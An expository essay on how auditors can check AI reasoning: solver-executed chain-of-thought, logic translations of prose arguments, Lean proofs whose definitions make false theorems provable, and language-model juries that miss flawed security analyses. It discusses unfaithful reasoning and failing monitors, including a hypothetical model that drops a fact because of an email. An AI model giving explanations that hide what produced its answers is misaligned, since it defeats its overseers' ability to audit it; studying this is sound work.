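A model's answer doesn't have to follow from the reasoning it writes in prose. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) includes an example about a man who sells Lego sets to buy video games. The model calculates that he must have had $200, then answers that he has no Lego sets left, without having calculated how many remain.

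Their method, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, prevents this by having a solver compute the answer. The model first breaks the question into smaller ones in English, noting which ones depend on others. It then answers them in a formal language suited to the task, such as Python for arithmetic, PDDL for planning, or Datalog, a logic programming language, for some factual questions. This is a shortened version of their Datalog program for whether an apple would sink in water.

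```
// What is the density of an apple?
Has_density("apple", 0.75).
// What is the density of water?
Has_density("water", 1).
// An apple sinks only if it is denser than water.
Answer() :- Has_density("apple", d1), Has_density("water", d2), d1 > d2.
```

The solver can't derive `Answer()`, so the answer is no. If someone changes the density in the trace from 0.75 to 1.2, the answer becomes yes. A model reasoning in prose might give the same answer whatever density the trace contained. The Python methods of Gao, Chen and their colleagues also compute the answer from the trace, but those researchers were mainly interested in accuracy, while Lyu and colleagues wanted an explanation that people could rely on.

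The guarantee covers only the code. The solver ignores the English comments, and the method doesn't ensure that they match the code, so an auditor who reads only the comments is again reading prose that may not have produced the answer.

The method also doesn't show why the model wrote that program. Lyu and colleagues call this stage "still opaque". The model may have remembered the density of an apple, or it may have decided that apples float and picked a number to fit. Likewise, the rule `release(R) :- consent(R).` shows that consent was enough to release record 17, but not whether the model misread the hospital's rule, overlooked the seal, or left the seal out because of the manager's email. An auditor can reject the program without knowing the reason, but knowing it would help them decide what else to check. A misreading would probably affect every program the model wrote from that rule,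 while an email might affect only the cases it mentioned.

A program can also be faithful but wrong. Pan and colleagues promise faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct", while Lyu and colleagues' guarantee holds for any program that runs. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, the model correctly answers that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its chain lists Afghanistan and India as parts of Pakistan.

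Lyu and colleagues had crowdworkers look for such errors in programs that had led to right answers. For the dataset that includes the Karachi question, the workers judged 66.7 percent of the programs to be completely correct. The researchers reviewed the programs marked as incorrect and found that 8.3 percent of those marks were mistaken. Mistaken marks made up 41.7 percent for questions about dates, partly because workers wrongly thought the code misused a Python library, and 100 percent for questions about family relationships, where the questions were ambiguous. The workers could therefore often recognise false facts but were less reliable about unfamiliar code. Because all the programs had given right answers, the study doesn't show how often people would catch one that gave a wrong answer.

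### Translations that change the argument

A translation can run without error and still differ in meaning from the original, as much of the PDDL did in the study by Vyas and colleagues. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) carries the same risk when it uses logic to check reasoning already written in prose.

In FoVer, a language model reads an argument and writes its premises and conclusion as logical formulas inside a Python function. The solver Z3 then checks whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion is false. If that is impossible, the conclusion follows. If the premises can't all be true together with the conclusion, they contradict it. Otherwise the result is undetermined. The model can also add "common knowledge", meaning unstated assumptions that the argument depends on.

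The prose trace about record 17 contains an ambiguous statement of the hospital's rule and omits the fact that the record is sealed. FoVer's verdict would depend on how the model translated the rule.

| Translation | Result for "the hospital may release record 17" |
|---|---|
| Consent is enough, and the seal only blocks a court order | Follows |
| The seal blocks release in both cases | Undetermined |
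| The seal blocks release in both cases, and the model adds that this record isn't sealed | Follows |

The solver is right each time, but the auditor would see a problem only in the second result. FoVer guards against some bad assumptions by rejecting premises that contradict each other, since any conclusion follows from a contradiction, and added assumptions that are identical to the conclusion. The assumption that the record isn't sealed would pass both checks. It would fail the contradiction check if the premises also included the fact that record 17 is sealed, so such a checker should receive the facts in the original question as well as those in the trace.

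Pei and colleagues tested FoVer on reasoning that language models had written and people had labelled for logical correctness, using 120 examples from each of two sets of questions. For comparison, the same models judged the reasoning directly.

| Questions and model | Direct judgement correct | Translations that ran | Correct when they ran | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 71.7% | 82.6% | 59.2% |
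| StrategyQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.8% | 82.5% | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| MuSiQue, GPT-4o | 55.0% | 80.8% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
| MuSiQue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 92.5% | 84.7% | 78.3% |

Between 8 and 17 percent of the translations that ran led to a wrong verdict. On FOLIO, the expert-written logic questions, the figure was 19 to 27 percent with a prompt designed for that dataset. Z3 applies the rules of logic correctly, so most of these errors probably came from the translation, although some human labels were also wrong. The mistranslation rate could be higher, because a faulty translation can still give the right verdict by luck.

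FoVer did better on MuSiQue, where the questions ask for specific facts, than on StrategyQA, where the wording is vaguer (one example asks about something "longer than every number discovered in Pi"). In many of the errors, missing information left a conclusion undetermined when the human label was definite. Letting GPT-4o add common knowledge raised accuracy from 67.8 to 82.6 percent on the StrategyQA translations that ran. These added assumptions often help, but the auditor has to read them because one false assumption can make a bad argument valid.

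### What remains to be read in a Lean proof

The same problem is clearest for mathematicians who use Lean. A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and its proof. Once Lean has accepted the proof, the auditor can skip it, however long it is. But the auditor still has to read the statement, and every definition it relies on, to find out what the proof establishes.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

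```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Fermat's theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but in Lean `ℕ` includes 0. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement and trying to would reveal the problem. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove, like the one in this file, is more dangerous.

```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
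  n > 1 ∧ ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = n

theorem every_prime_is_seven (p : Nat) (h : IsPrime p) : p = 7 := by
  have h1 : 1 = p := h.2 1 ⟨p, by omega⟩
  have h2 : p > 1 := h.1
  omega
```

The definition should require every divisor `d` of a prime number `n` to be either 1 or `n`. It leaves out the 1, so it requires every divisor to equal `n`. Since 1 divides every number, `n` would have to be 1, but the definition also requires `n` to be greater than 1, so no number counts as prime. The theorem that every prime is 7 is therefore true under this definition. Nobody would believe this conclusion, but the same definition would support any other claim about all primes. If the claim were plausible, an auditor who read only the theorem would have no reason to doubt it.

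In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested seven tiny files, including five that appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one that treats 1 as prime. Three of these misleading files passed every automated check, including a check by a separate program, and only reading the statement and definitions exposed them. Software caught the other three, which relied on added axioms, placeholders or a way of skipping Lean's final check.

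The amount an auditor has to read varies widely. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. But the theorem needs little more than whole numbers and powers, so a correct statement of it is short. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom used AI agents to formalize, is much harder to state. The Xena blog reports that the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

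The author considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that this statement is right. That makes sense for a theorem that gives a complete list. If a definition described the wrong group, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But relying on a proof would not have caught the faulty definition of a prime, because that definition made the theorem easier to prove. A proof is also little evidence that a hospital's rule is right, because a solver will accept a wrong rule as readily as a right one.

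Sometimes the Lean code proves something other than the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only one of the paper's corollaries, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

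In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalizing mathematics on a large scale, but they are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as quickly as possible and expect lasting damage if people do it badly. Google DeepMind warns in *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalizations, that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the original ones.

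Mathematicians can reduce the number of definitions they have to read by using those in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have already checked. An auditor of record 17 has no such library. The model defines terms such as `authorised` and `sealed` anew for each policy, so someone has to check the definitions each time.

### Separate evidence for the trace and for the auditor

A faithful trace is useful for auditing only if the auditor can judge it. Li and colleagues therefore argue that evidence of faithfulness can't replace evidence that a monitor works, or the reverse. They want researchers to report separately on whether the trace reflects the model's computation, whether the answer depends on the trace, and whether the monitor can detect the problem, and to mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. Running a program in a solver settles whether the answer depends on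 the trace, but the other two questions need separate tests.

A monitor can fail even when it has the code and a reference answer. A jury of language models had both and still accepted a model's faulty security analysis, which two human reviewers rejected. In C, a null character marks the end of a piece of text. The program measured some text with `strlen`, set aside enough memory for two copies, and made the copies with `strcpy` and `strcat`. According to the analysis, null characters inside the text would make `strlen` count too few characters, so the copies would overflow the memory. But `strcpy` and `strcat` stop at the same null character as `strlen`, so they never copy more than it counted.

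The jury marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses from three models as incorrect, and it often called an analysis partially correct when people did not. When the researchers required quotations from the code as evidence for each part of a claimed flaw, the jury became too strict and accepted almost no analysis as fully correct. On one model's analyses, the two human reviewers agreed with each other moderately well (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the jury's agreement with either of them was only about 0.15.

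Clearer writing would not have helped the jury much, because the analysis was already coherent and its mistake was a false claim about the C language. Li and colleagues suggest executing a reported exploit to get evidence that doesn't depend on a reader's judgement. Here, running the program on text containing null characters would have shown that the copies fit.
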